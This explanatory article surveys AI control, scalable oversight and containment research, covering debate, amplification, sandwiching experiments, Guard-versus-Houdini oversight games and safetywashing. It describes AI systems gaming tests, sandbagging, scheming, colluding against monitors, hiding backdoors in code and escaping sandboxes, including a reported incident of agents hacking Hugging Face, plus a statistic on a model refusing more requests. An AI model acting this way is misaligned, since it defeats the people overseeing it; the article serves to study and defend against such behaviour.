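# How AI control and scalable oversight relate to capabilities research and governance

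## What are AI control, scalable oversight and containment?

AI control, scalable oversight and containment are three lines of technical research on keeping capable AI systems supervised and limited. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to give reliable feedback on AI work that people cannot easily check by themselves. AI control consists of measures to keep an AI system from causing serious harm even if it is misaligned, meaning inclined to act in ways its developer does not want. Containment limits what a system can reach or affect, for example by isolating it from networks. All three are closely related to two much larger activities, capabilities research and AI governance. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. AI governance covers the laws, standards, company policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI,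 and the study of these.

The terms overlap, but an example helps distinguish them. Suppose a company lets an AI agent write code for its own systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can carry out complex tasks with little or no human oversight, such as creating files, acting on the web or delegating work to other agents. One morning, an engineer asks the agent to speed up the billing database. By lunch, it has read the existing code, rewritten forty files, run the tests and deployed the new version. Companies already use agents for such work. In *Securing the future of AI agents*, Shah and Flynn (2026) describe a prototype monitoring system inside Google, where their team has analysed a million tasks by coding agents.

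Capabilities researchers study how to make the agent finish longer and harder jobs, with fewer errors and for less money. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models (such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), compete to make these improvements.

### Two goals for safety research

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI and tests ways of reducing its risks, runs a funding programme called the Alignment Project. *Our priority research areas*, the programme's agenda, invites work on either of two challenges. One is to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even when the systems may attempt them. The other is to design systems that do not attempt such actions. In the billing case, meeting the first challenge would keep a hidden flaw from getting through, while meeting the second would produce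 an agent that never plants one.

Alignment is the effort to design AI systems that do not attempt harm and that try to do what their developers or users intend. People use these terms loosely. For example, the Institute's programme is named after alignment but funds both kinds of work. Alignment is separate from ability. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as what a system can do and how competently, and alignment as its propensity to use those capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. A coding agent may be excellent with databases but still switch off a failing test so that the job looks finished.

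Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a widely used alignment technique. People rate a model's answers, or pick the better of two. The developer turns these judgements into a reward signal and uses it to train the model towards answers that people rate highly. Engineers could train the coding agent this way by rating its changes to the code. But a rating reflects only what the rater noticed. If a change reads well but contains a flaw that nobody spotted, it gets a high rating, and training rewards the flaw along with the tidy code.

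Scalable oversight is research on that gap. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the problem as supplying accurate training supervision when the task is too complex for people to understand and verify directly. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), ordinary supervision breaks down when the agent works faster than a person can review or works outside the reviewer's expertise. Two older definitions of scalable oversight, both cited in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), each lean towards one of these situations. Amodei and colleagues (2016) wrote about making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) wrote about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. A company that is short of reviewers' time can hire more reviewers, but that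 is less help if its agent writes better database code than anyone it could hire. The main question for oversight researchers is how a reviewer who could not have written the code can judge whether it is right.

One proposal for scalable oversight is debate, in which AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments. Other methods supervise the intermediate steps of a task as well as its result. The evidence for debate is mainly theoretical, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, and step-by-step supervision works best in mathematics, where somebody can verify each step. Open-ended work on a company's code is often harder to check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) reports no documented case of a frontier developer using scalable oversight protocols in production. It also reports no known literature on extending human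 oversight to large volumes of AI output such as code. The company with the billing database would need that kind of oversight.

### Control and containment

Control research begins from the possibility that alignment has failed. In Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026), Rohin Shah, who leads a safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, asked how the company can still limit the harm if alignment, the first line of defence, fails.

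Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* gives the strict definition of control. A developer has control over a model if the developer's safeguards would prevent unacceptable outcomes even when the model deliberately tries to get round them. Similarly, a company that takes security seriously plans for the chance that one of its employees is working against it. For the coding agent, a control researcher asks whether the company would stop it in time if it tried to plant a back door in the billing system. With such safeguards in place, a catastrophe would require both alignment and control to fail.

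Redwood Research also argues that control is easier to test than alignment. Testers know roughly how to measure whether a model is able to defeat a set of safeguards. Alignment is much harder to establish, because a misaligned model may behave well for as long as somebody is testing it. Still, tests of ability can also mislead. A model can underperform on purpose, which Bengio and colleagues call "sandbagging", and a tester who misses this will overrate the safeguards. Redwood Research does not expect control to work for arbitrarily powerful systems. It hopes control will work for some of the first systems that could substantially reduce the risk from later ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that nobody has yet demonstrated a full safety case for control, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for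 a stated use.

Control researchers can ask their question without believing that the coding agent is hostile. Shah and Flynn report that most of the events flagged by Google's monitoring involved no adversarial intent; often the agent had misread the task or overreached in trying to complete it. The research literature does not settle whether agents are hostile. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". That grade describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability, and covers models only up to mid-2025. Control appeals to developers facing this uncertainty because the safeguards are supposed to hold whether or not the agent is hostile.

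Containment is concerned with which files, networks and passwords an agent can reach, and which of them its job requires. The usual tool is sandboxing, which Bengio and colleagues define as restricting a system's ability to affect the outside world directly, for example by limiting its internet access or its permission to change files. These limits apply equally whether the agent is misaligned or merely mistaken. Shah and Flynn class sandboxing among the traditional safeguards that alignment and control build on.

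However, containment offers only limited protection in the billing case. An agent whose job is to change the billing system needs permission to do so, and containment cannot distinguish good changes from bad ones. A person or another AI system has to check what the agent does. Control research therefore includes monitoring and intervention as well as containment.

AI control also includes much of scalable oversight. Redwood Research treats checking whether an AI system's actions are subtly dangerous as a scalable oversight problem, with the added difficulty that AI systems helping with the check may be colluding against it. Scalable oversight therefore falls partly under both of the Alignment Project's challenges. Developers can use a better method of judging code to provide training feedback, which helps produce an agent that does not attempt harm. They can also use it to inspect each change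 before it goes into service, which helps stop an agent that does attempt harm.

### The regulator

A regulator needs to know who must be told if an AI agent does damage, who outside the company has checked the safeguards, and whether the company's own promises are enough. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. After the incident, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, raised similar questions in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the minister for AI. She asked what reporting requirements covered such incidents, how confident the government was in developers' testing before deployment, and whether voluntary commitments remained sufficient or the government was considering new statutory requirements.

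In governance, "human oversight" means something wider than scalable oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides the work among several roles: an operator may watch single outputs, a domain expert may review borderline cases, developers may study the system's behaviour over time, and a compliance officer may monitor how the operators and developers communicate. A company could fill all these roles and still have nobody who can tell whether the agent's database code is sound.

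### Three meanings of "control"

The word "control" often causes confusion in this field. Its oldest and broadest sense comes from engineering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines control in this sense in its glossary, as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed, often in a feedback loop. An engineer who notices that new billing code is slow and restores the old version is exercising this kind of control, even if nobody suspects the AI agent involved of misbehaving.

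The research sense is the narrow one that Redwood Research uses: the safeguards hold even if the system is misaligned and working against them.

Politicians use "control" in a broader sense. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails for an international agreement. One is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. This covers alignment, monitoring and intervention. The other three concern governance: openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. Control in this sense is a condition of a whole society, in which elected governments and the public stay in charge, so no test of one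 company's safeguards could establish it.

A coding agent that is perfectly aligned but unmonitored counts as controlled under one definition and uncontrolled under another. Uuk and colleagues would call it controllable, because they count control as lost only when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, and they hold that alignment with the developer is sufficient for control, though not necessary. On Redwood Research's definition, the company has no control, because nothing would have stopped the agent had it been misaligned. The two positions differ mostly in what they mean by "control", rather than in their views on safety. Uuk and colleagues also borrow from Roman Yampolskiy a list of four types of control, which range from following orders literally to acting, without waiting for a command, on what the system believes people would approve. Those types describe how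 a system interprets its instructions, which is closer to alignment than to anything a control researcher builds.

From here on, "AI control" refers only to the narrow research sense. "Monitoring and intervention" refers to the engineers' sense, and "people staying in charge" refers to the political sense.

### Two boundaries

The coding agent shows why the boundary with capabilities research is hard to draw. Suppose an oversight researcher finds a way for reviewers to catch subtle errors in database code. The company can use it to keep bad changes out of the billing system. It can also use the results in training to produce a better programmer, which is what the capabilities researcher wants. The boundary with governance is also unclear. The company's staff can monitor a record of everything the agent did as a control measure, and a regulator can request the same record as evidence. The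 AI Security Institute describes its work as "Rigorous AI research to enable advanced AI governance", which places it on both sides of that boundary.

These distinctions matter partly because they affect funding. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues note that investment in capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts, and a funder who wants to correct the balance has to be able to tell safety work from capabilities work. Public accounts do not always show how much money goes to each kind of work. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the British Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but that single figure does not show the share for each.

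A graduate who joins a frontier developer's oversight team to reduce risk faces the same difficulty, and has good reason to ask whether the work will mainly improve the product. Senior appointments can also raise doubts about loyalties. In her letter to the minister, Onwurah objected to Matt Clifford's plan to remain chair of ARIA while taking a global lobbying role with Anthropic. ARIA is a public body that invests taxpayers' money in research, much of it related to AI. She called this a "clear conflict of interest" and asked what the government had done to protect confidence in ARIA's independence.

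Public trust in the safeguards is no easier to secure. The AI Security Institute has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). When the company with the coding agent announces that its systems are safe, an outsider needs to know what the claim is based on. It might be a control test that assumed the agent was hostile, a more capable agent that makes fewer mistakes, or a written policy that nobody outside the company has checked.

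## How did the three lines of research come to divide the work?

Containment is the oldest of the three. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied what they called an Oracle AI, a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. They were concerned with machines far more intelligent than people, with goals that might be flawed. Making such a machine safe in general had turned out to be harder than expected, so they asked whether an Oracle AI would be easier to manage. They considered various methods of control and were mostly pessimistic about them.

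Nobody could test those methods in 2012, because no such machine existed. Even without a test, though, it is clear that confining an oracle doesn't control what happens once its answers leave the box. Someone who asks an oracle how to treat a disease has to decide whether to follow its advice, and if the oracle knows far more medicine than they do, confining it doesn't help them decide.

### Too little time to check

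The term "scalable oversight" comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), which uses the example of a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, the robot's designers would reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the result closely for a few hours. That would take too long for every training example, so the designers rely on quicker signals, such as whether the user seems pleased or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot that learns from those signals may learn to hide the mess under the rug.

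Amodei and colleagues mainly suggested a variant of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. The robot would see its true reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, but the designers would score it on all of them. To do well, it would have to learn which easily obtained signals predict the true reward, and under what conditions. In one version, it could also ask to see the true reward on the attempts where that would teach it most. As a first experiment, they proposed revealing the reward on a random 10% of attempts at a simple balancing task, to test whether the system would learn nearly as fast as when it saw every reward. They added that a good method would probably be useful for reinforcement learning regardless of its effect on safety.

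Amodei and colleagues assumed that the user was a competent judge, who would know whether the office was clean after spending a few hours in it. Two years later, researchers at OpenAI studied questions that a person might get wrong no matter how much time they had.

### Debate and amplification

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game for two AI systems and a human judge. Both systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. That system wins and the other loses, and training pushes each system towards whatever wins.

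"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two systems debating where someone should go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards it until the first system points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the one line of argument that the two opponents chose by attacking each other's weakest points, rather than a full list of the arguments for and against each place, which could be enormous.

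The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether the claim holds in a given setting, but they offered a mathematical argument for what debate could achieve if both sides played perfectly. The argument comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them.

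The human judge in a debate can be modelled as a program H that can do only quick calculations (in technical terms, calculations in polynomial time). If H answers a question q alone, it can solve the class of problems known as P. If an AI system proposes a solution x and H only has to check it, H can solve the larger class NP, where the answer is yes if there is some x for which H(q, x) accepts. If an opponent can then give a reply y, the condition becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts". Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, debate with perfect play on both sides covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory but unlimited time. Most experts believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

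Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can catch a false answer without doing the count itself. Suppose one debater states how many primes there are below a million. It must also state how many fall in the lower half of that range, which fixes the number for the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent points to that half. The first debater then has to split it in the same way. After about twenty rounds, they are arguing over a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

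Irving and colleagues called these arguments analogies, since real systems do not play perfectly and people are not programs. Their one experiment, which involved no people or language, used an image classifier as the judge. The classifier saw only a few pixels from a picture of a handwritten digit while two debaters competed to convince it. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

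The other 2018 proposal is cooperative. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, called it iterated amplification, and it works as follows:

1. A person takes a hard question and breaks it into easier subquestions.
2. Copies of the current AI system answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
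4. The system trains on the finished answer, so that it can later produce something similar in one go.
5. The person starts again on new questions, now with slightly better helpers.

At first, the system answers at random and the person does all the work. Then the system learns to answer simple questions, which helps the person answer slightly harder ones, and the system learns from those answers in turn. At every stage, the person working with several copies of the system does a little better than the system alone, so it always has something to learn. Christiano and colleagues hoped that the final system would approximate an exponentially large team of copies of the person. Such a team could, for example, find the largest risks in a hundred-page design document even if no member read more than a few lines.

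Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, using a hand-written program in place of the person. The system learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. They acknowledged that the experiments did not show whether people can break up real problems in the same way, which is the most important assumption.

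In debate, each side has an opponent looking for its mistakes. In amplification, independent copies of one system answer the subquestions with no such opponent, so a flaw that all the copies share could pass into the final answer. Both methods are applied during training. Irving and colleagues called alignment "a training-time problem" because it is hard to repair a system's behaviour afterwards. Once training is over, their debaters can state their answers without debating.

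### An experiment with non-experts

Testing such methods properly seems to require an AI system that knows more than its supervisors, and in 2022 no system was broadly more able than people. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) worked around this problem with sandwiching, an idea of Ajeya Cotra's. The researcher picks a task on which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts judge the results at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a model that has absorbed both good research and a lot of nonsense, and doctors then judge the advice.

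Bowman's team, most of them at Anthropic, ran a simplified version with ten hired participants, five for each of two tasks. One task used exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, many of which need specialist knowledge. The other used questions from the QuALITY dataset about a short story of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the whole story. Participants answered 100 questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter language model, then another 100 without it. All the questions were multiple choice, so the team used existing answer keys in place of experts.

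| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, votes combined | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Expert level (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than the model alone and better than they did unaided. Their notes suggest they did this by learning to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic, and by checking its answers. On the exam questions, they asked it separately whether each possible answer was true or false, restarting the conversation each time, and looked for contradictions. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and then searched the text for it.

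The result is encouraging, but it comes from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues dropped one participant from each group for scoring too well without the model (84% on the exam questions, 89% on the stories), since the design requires people who know less than the model. They also showed participants the correct answer after every question, which no supervisor of a superhuman system could count on. Another worry is that the model's help turned slight underconfidence into slight overconfidence on the exam questions, where participants' average confidence rose from 54% to 80% while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. When the combined vote had the highest confidence the scale allowed, which the team counted as 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

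The participants only chatted with the model, so the study did not test debate or amplification. Bowman and colleagues wanted methods that would still work on models "acting intentionally to mislead us". Their assistant made many mistakes, but nobody had set it up to deceive.

### Control gets a name

In December 2023, Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and two colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *AI Control*, which dealt with that missing case. In a simple programming setting, they tested whether a given set of safeguards would hold against a model that was trying to get round them. Shlegeris had co-written the amplification paper five years earlier. Redwood Research's *Reading List* dates the essay *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* to May 2024 and describes it as the original explanation of why control is worth studying.

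Some of the ideas in AI control are older than the name. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues suggested "trip wires", deliberate weak points that a well-behaved system would leave alone and that would alert its designers if it touched one. According to Redwood Research, technical researchers had mostly either concentrated on alignment or failed to distinguish it from control. Newcomers from machine learning often proposed control as a reason for optimism, and specialists usually dismissed it, arguing that powerful AI systems would hide their intentions and help one another evade any checks. Redwood Research agreed that this objection defeated the simple proposals, but made a narrower claim that depended on a substantial effort by developers.

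Control also sounds a lot like containment, often called "boxing". In the podcast episode *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt*, Daniel Filan (2024) asked how the two differ. Greenblatt conceded that one could more or less rename control "boxing" but thought the name misleading, because people who talk about boxing usually picture an immensely powerful system that is allowed to do almost nothing. He was thinking of systems roughly as able as people, with the wide permissions they would need to get much work done. Safety would then depend heavily on monitoring their actions, partly with the help of weaker models.

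### From motives to abilities

Shlegeris told Filan that a model might not deliberately cause harm, either because it doesn't try to or because it tries and fails.

To show that a model will not try to act against its developer, the developer needs to know about the model's motives, which good behaviour in tests cannot establish. Researchers are also not sure how their own methods affect those motives. Greenblatt said it was unclear whether training on better feedback would make a model more or less likely to act against its developer. If testers catch a model doing something terrible and train the behaviour away, the training may have made the model aligned or taught it to hide better.

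A developer can show that a model would fail to get past its safeguards by studying its abilities rather than its motives. A red team is a group of people who play the attacker and look for the most damaging thing the model could do under the planned safeguards. Greenblatt wanted such teams to search for the best possible plan instead of guessing what a hostile AI would think of, just as cryptographers do not study the psychology of codebreakers. The team has more time than the model, knows more about the safeguards and can try again after a failure, so if it finds no way through, the model probably would not either.

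These tests can still understate the risk. Redwood Research calls a model "scheming" if it conceals its misalignment in order to gain power later. If the tests led to an estimate below 1% for the chance that a scheming model would cause a catastrophe, Redwood thought the true figure would more likely be 5% to 20%, because the red team may have missed the best attack or the testers may have underrated the model.

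Models' motives also matter again when a developer chooses which models to trust as monitors. Redwood Research knew of only one way to be confident that a model is not scheming: showing that it is not capable enough to scheme. In 2024, Shlegeris was sure that GPT-4 was too weak to plot against anyone. Shlegeris based this partly on long experience of talking to it and partly on its poor answers about how to seize power, but wished for a better argument.

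The table describes typical work in each line of research as it stands now. Plenty of projects fall between the columns.

| | Containment | Scalable oversight | AI control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers assume about the model | Nothing about its motives; it might do harm through anything it can reach | It may know more than the people who judge it | It may be misaligned and working against the safeguards |
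| When it acts | Testing and use | Mainly training | Mainly testing and use |
| What researchers measure | Which files, networks and tools the model can reach | How often reviewers judge correctly, by comparison with experts or known answers | Whether a red team playing the model can cause serious harm before anyone catches it |
| What failure looks like | The model gets out of its limits, or does harm within them | Reviewers approve bad work, and training rewards it | A harmful act succeeds before anyone can stop it |

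### How large a gap can an overseer bridge?

Scalable oversight and control both depend on a weaker party judging a stronger one. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), researchers had found by 2024 that weak language models can judge strong ones in some conditions, but not when the gap in ability is too large.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how success depends on the gap. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. To rate the players, they borrowed the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings gives the chance of winning. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, then

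chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%. A Guard whose rating in the game is 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

A model's skill at a game can differ from its general ability. Engels and colleagues therefore rated each model separately as Guard and as Houdini, and compared both ratings with its general score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. They assumed that skill stays flat while a model is too weak to play the game, rises in a straight line as general ability grows, and flattens again once the model plays as well as the game allows, as happens in noughts and crosses.

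The study used four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, a judge chooses between two debaters. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another inspects the program. In Wargames, a model inside a fictional AI company tries to escape while another tries to prevent it. In Debate, extra ability helped judges but not debaters, which is what an overseer would hope for. In Backdoor Code, it helped the model hiding the fault more than the inspector.

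Engels and colleagues then calculated what would happen if developers crossed a large capability gap in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. Every stage has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Three stages that each have a 90% chance of success have a 73% chance overall. Extra stages make each gap smaller but add chances to fail, and the team worked out the best number of stages for each game.

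For a gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight succeeded an estimated 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. Debate's rate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The rates fall further with stronger systems. Engels and colleagues had in mind safety standards from other industries, such as the American target for nuclear reactors of less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation. In their games, oversight failed between about half and nine-tenths of the time.

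These figures may not predict how future models will perform, because they come from lines fitted to games between models that are now old, and the Houdinis were ordinary models instructed to misbehave. The team would have preferred to train models as attackers but could not, because many of the models were proprietary. The debates were also simple, and other forms of debate might do better. Still, the experiment gives little support for relying on oversight alone. A developer who did so would need the gap to stay small and oversight to work repeatedly. If oversight fails with probability p each time, the chance of getting through n rounds without a failure is (1 − p)^n. With p at 10%, that chance falls below one half by the seventh round.

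Control has the same weakness when the gap grows too large, but control researchers can compensate for poor judgement in other ways. If nobody can tell whether the coding agent's changes to the billing database are sound, the company can restrict the agent's access or give the job to a weaker model.

### Where the lines still overlap

Redwood Research calls it a misconception that control is simply oversight of a hostile model. Careful human review is slow and expensive, so it can cover only some of a model's actions, and a few bad actions are enough to do serious damage. Cheaper automatic checks have to cover the rest and decide which actions a person should review. These checks must also be good at judging actions, because a monitor that cannot detect a subtle flaw in code will pass it, however well the company has arranged everything else.

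An AI overseer may also be untrustworthy. Engels and colleagues warn that two advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. In amplification, the helpers are copies of the system in training. When developers oversee models in stages, the model they did not trust at one stage becomes the trusted overseer at the next. Control researchers can avoid this by using an older, weaker monitor that is too limited to plot. But this widens the capability gap that Engels and colleagues found damaging, so a developer may have to choose between an overseer it can trust and one that understands the work.

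### Control from 2024 to 2026

Few people worked on control when it first appeared. In late 2023, a user called Gavin reviewed alignment research in a post on the forum LessWrong and guessed that Redwood Research's work on control tests occupied the equivalent of ten full-time staff. Gavin wrote that the large developers seemed to be "betting the farm on scalable oversight".

In April 2026, Redwood Research and FAR.AI, another AI safety organisation, hosted the second ControlConf, an annual conference on AI control that drew 200 researchers, engineers and policy specialists. *ControlConf 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of the event, describes the field a year earlier as scattered papers, a few blog posts, and dedicated teams at Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. FAR.AI has an interest in presenting the field as growing, and attendance mainly shows that people are curious about it.

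The systems developers had begun to use are stronger evidence. OpenAI reported that it was monitoring its internal coding agents with frontier models that could read the agents' written reasoning. It had found several kinds of misbehaviour but no scheming, although this was before its agents hacked Hugging Face in July. Anthropic had added a mode to its coding tool, Claude Code, in which a model approves or blocks each action so that the user need not approve every command. Anthropic and Meta had begun to publish tests of whether an agent can pursue a hidden task alongside its main one, and a researcher from METR, an independent evaluator, had spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. FAR.AI calls such systems "control-like", which is a fair hedge because the Claude Code mode is a convenience as well as a safeguard.

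Control researchers have also broadened the kinds of models they consider. One talk at the conference dealt with models that are not plotting and mostly aim to score well on the task in front of them. Such a model might do sloppy work wherever nobody can easily check it, which is similar to the cleaning robot problem.

Researchers, some of them at the AI Security Institute, were still developing new forms of debate for scalable oversight in 2025, as *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* shows. But control and scalable oversight have partly swapped the positions they held in 2023. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes control techniques in use on running AI agents, while scalable oversight protocols still have no known use in production. One likely reason is that a company can add a monitor to an agent it already has, whereas debate would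 change how it trains the model. Developers disclose little about their training, so the difference may be smaller than it looks.

Even if developers use control more widely, someone has to decide separately when the risks of letting AI systems do AI research have become excessive. Control techniques do not identify that limit, as the same paper on comprehension audits points out. The opening speaker at ControlConf raised the possibility that developers already have enough safety techniques but are unwilling to give up capability to use them.

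## How can safety research be told apart from capabilities research?

Suppose a charity that funds AI safety has to choose between two proposals. One team wants to train models to admit when they are unsure, and the other wants to help reviewers find subtle errors in AI-written code. Both teams describe their work as safety research, and both projects would probably also lead to a better product. The charity could apply three tests, which often give different answers: what the teams intend, whether their results would improve safety more than general capability, and whether safety and capability scores tend to rise together across existing models.

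### Intentions

In practice, people often judge whether work is safety research by the researchers' intentions and reputations. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) observe in *Safetywashing* that people treat research from a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety research by default, even when they would see the same work as an ordinary capabilities paper if it were framed differently and had different authors. They define safetywashing as presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety. Some of it is public relations by companies that want to look responsible, and some comes from researchers who describe their work in whatever terms a grantmaker favours.

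Even a sincere safety researcher can end up advancing capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, give the example of training a model on people's preferences, as RLHF does. The aim may be a model that does what its users want. But users prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences about summaries or code tends to make a model more capable in general.

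Hendrycks and Mazeika are also skeptical of teams who argue that they should race to build powerful AI first because their motives are the purest. The two researchers doubt that any team could reliably stay ahead. Even if one could, they think that putting more resources into safety research might reduce the risk more.

A team's intentions still help predict what it will do next. A project involves many decisions that no proposal can specify, such as which result to follow up and what to publish. A team that wants to reduce risk will probably make these decisions differently from one that wants to top a leaderboard. But once a method is public, its inventor's motives matter less, because anyone can use it for any purpose.

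### Differential progress

The idea of differential progress goes back to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on threats to human survival. Bostrom recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people against the dangerous ones, and called this differential technological development. The order in which technologies arrive matters because a defence is most useful if it is ready before the danger.

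Hendrycks and Mazeika applied the idea to individual AI projects. Suppose a researcher starts from model A and could turn it into either model B or model C. Both do better than A on the same measure of safety, but only C is also more capable in general. Model B is the clearer improvement, because C's overall effect on safety is uncertain. Model C might have fewer accidents, but it could also do more damage if someone misused it or its developers lost control of it. Hendrycks and Mazeika call model C's gain in general capability a "capabilities externality".

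For example, a model can become more truthful by learning more facts, getting better at estimating how likely it is to be right, or lying less. Hendrycks and Mazeika regard the first as ordinary capabilities progress and advise safety researchers to aim for the other two. By that standard, the charity should like the team that wants models to admit uncertainty, as long as the team doesn't just train models to be right more often.

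Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring how a new method affects both the safety goal and performance on standard capability tests. They illustrate this with anomaly detection, in which a system flags inputs unlike those it learned from. Among ordinary image classifiers, the more accurate ones were also better at spotting anomalies. Building a more accurate classifier would therefore improve detection too, but only as much as that trend predicted. Some methods improved detection with little change in accuracy, which Hendrycks and Mazeika call differential progress.

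An experiment at OpenAI comes close to this test. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compares two models trained from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. One received only ordinary training data. For the other, the team replaced 5% of that data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The second model did better on 44 of 53 independently built evaluations, covering alignment, safety and health, and significantly worse on three. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. The team found no loss on its tests of instruction-following and intelligence, so the result looks more like model B than model C. One drawback was that the second model refused more requests. On an evaluation about emotional reliance, for example, it refused 40% of the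 time, compared with 7% for the first.

Paired measurements settle the easy cases, where safety improves and capability stays the same. Cases where both improve are harder, because nobody knows how much added safety makes up for a given gain in capability. If a method halves the number of harmful answers and also makes a model 10% better at programming, whether the balance has improved depends on how much harm the model could do with its better programming skills. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "safety-capabilities ratio" only loosely, since the two have no common unit.

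Their more cautious advice is to avoid general capability gains altogether. They argue that safety researchers don't need to advance capabilities to study the problems of stronger systems, because other people will advance capabilities anyway and there is plenty to study in the meantime. This advice would count against the charity's second team, whose method could also help train a better programmer.

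### Comparing scores across models

In *Safetywashing*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and ten co-authors tried to replace verbal arguments of this kind with statistics. They wanted to know which safety benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models) mostly measure general capability. The models they tested, such as Llama 3, Mixtral and Qwen 1.5, date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than today's, so the figures describe only models from that period.

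Their method works as follows:

1. Put the scores of m models on b capability benchmarks into a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. For the main analysis, Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks, including exam questions, school mathematics and common-sense reasoning.
2. Rescale each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores does not dominate.
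3. Find the first principal component, PC1. This is a list of weights, one per benchmark, chosen so that the weighted total differs as much as possible from model to model.
4. Use those weights to give each model a single capability score. For model i, the score is (B · PC1)ᵢ.
5. Take a safety benchmark, arrange its scores so that higher means safer, and calculate the Spearman correlation between those scores and the capability scores.

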